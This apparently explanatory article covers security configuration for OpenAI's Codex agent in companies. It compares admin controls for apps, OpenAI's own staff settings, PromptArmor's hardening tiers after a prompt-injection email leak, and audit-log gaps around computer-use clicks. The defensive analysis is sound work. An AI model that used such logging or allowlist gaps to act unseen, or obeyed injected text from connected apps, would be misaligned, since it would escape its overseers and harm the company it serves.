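Plugin access has its own settings. According to a November copy of OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new plugins and apps are generally off by default for Enterprise and Edu workspaces, though new workspaces start with a selected set of apps on. Apps are on by default in Business workspaces, so a company on that plan has to turn off any it doesn't want.

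For many apps, administrators can allow reading but not writing, and can decide whether actions the app adds later become available automatically. Some apps also let them exclude content. In Google Drive, for example, an Enterprise company can block a whole shared drive but not an individual folder.

These settings apply to the connected app, not to the same service on the employee's screen. To keep Codex out of Slack, a company would have to block the application and the website as well as the plugin.

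### OpenAI's rules for its own staff

The settings OpenAI published for its employees on 8 May are moderately strict. Web searches use only the stored copy. Commands can reach Microsoft's sign-in page and OpenAI's sites without approval, but not pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. Employees have to sign in through OpenAI's ChatGPT workspace, so they can't use personal accounts. OpenAI combines cloud requirements with rules stored on the Macs, so some limits should remain if the requirements fail to download.

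OpenAI restricts routine work less. A second model reviews many requests that would otherwise go to the employee. Some commands also run outside the sandbox without approval, including some that look up information about services on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. OpenAI allows these because they only read data. But its rule for `kubectl get` would also match a command that displays stored passwords, if the employee's account has access to them.

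The post doesn't cover computer use or Memories. Other companies can copy OpenAI's approach to commands, but they can't tell from the post whether OpenAI's own staff let Codex operate their email or browser.

### PromptArmor's advice

PromptArmor, which had found the email leak, published *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) on 3 May. The guide invites readers to contact the company for custom advice, so PromptArmor benefits if configuring Codex securely looks difficult. The guide offers three sets of restrictions.

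| Setting | High utility | Balanced | Security-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | On | Off | Off |
| Memories | On | On | Off |
| Connected apps | On | On | Off |
| Sandbox modes | All three | Read-only and workspace-write | Read-only |
| Web search | Live or stored | Stored | Off |

Turning computer use off in the balanced version is reasonable, since employers at the time had no documented way to limit it to particular applications. But that version leaves connected apps on, and PromptArmor's own attack used one. The company does separately advise restricting plugins that bring in text from outsiders, such as email.

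PromptArmor's guide recommends enabling computer use for general office workers and disabling it for programmers, even though it also warns that less technical users are less familiar with the risks. PromptArmor may assume that programmers can do their work through commands, while office workers need Codex to click through apps.

Some of PromptArmor's sample lines also differ from OpenAI's documentation. PromptArmor writes `allowed_approval_reviewers` where OpenAI has `allowed_approvals_reviewers`, and its line for the built-in browser uses the key for browser use. An administrator who copied these lines without testing them could leave a setting unrestricted.

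On 29 April, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which limits the risk of prompt injection in ChatGPT. According to PromptArmor, the mode did not affect Codex.

### Do audit records include clicks?

Enterprise and Edu customers can export records of Codex activity through OpenAI's Compliance API. According to a 26 May copy of OpenAI's *Governance*, the records include the text of prompts and responses, the user, the time and the model. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to download them regularly. The records don't cover Codex use with an API key.

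PromptArmor wrote, quoting OpenAI, that the records left out Codex use on employees' own computers. That may have been true of an earlier version, but OpenAI's May page lists no such exception for people who sign in through ChatGPT. September documentation from Elastic, which makes log-search software, includes a sample record from the command-line version of Codex, which runs on the user's machine.

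Elastic's list of fields is more detailed than OpenAI's page and covers the tools Codex called, each call's input and result, and whether someone approved the call. It has no field for clicks, screenshots or the names of Mac applications. Clicks may be recorded as tool calls, but neither company confirms this. Even if they are, the recorded coordinates would not necessarily show which button was clicked.

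Suppose an employee asks Codex to pay an invoice in an accounting program, and the money goes to the wrong supplier. The company should be able to find the request and Codex's final report. The accounting program will probably record the payment under the employee's name, because Codex was using their account. To find out whether Codex or the employee made the payment, the company might have to compare the times in the two records and ask the employee what they remember.
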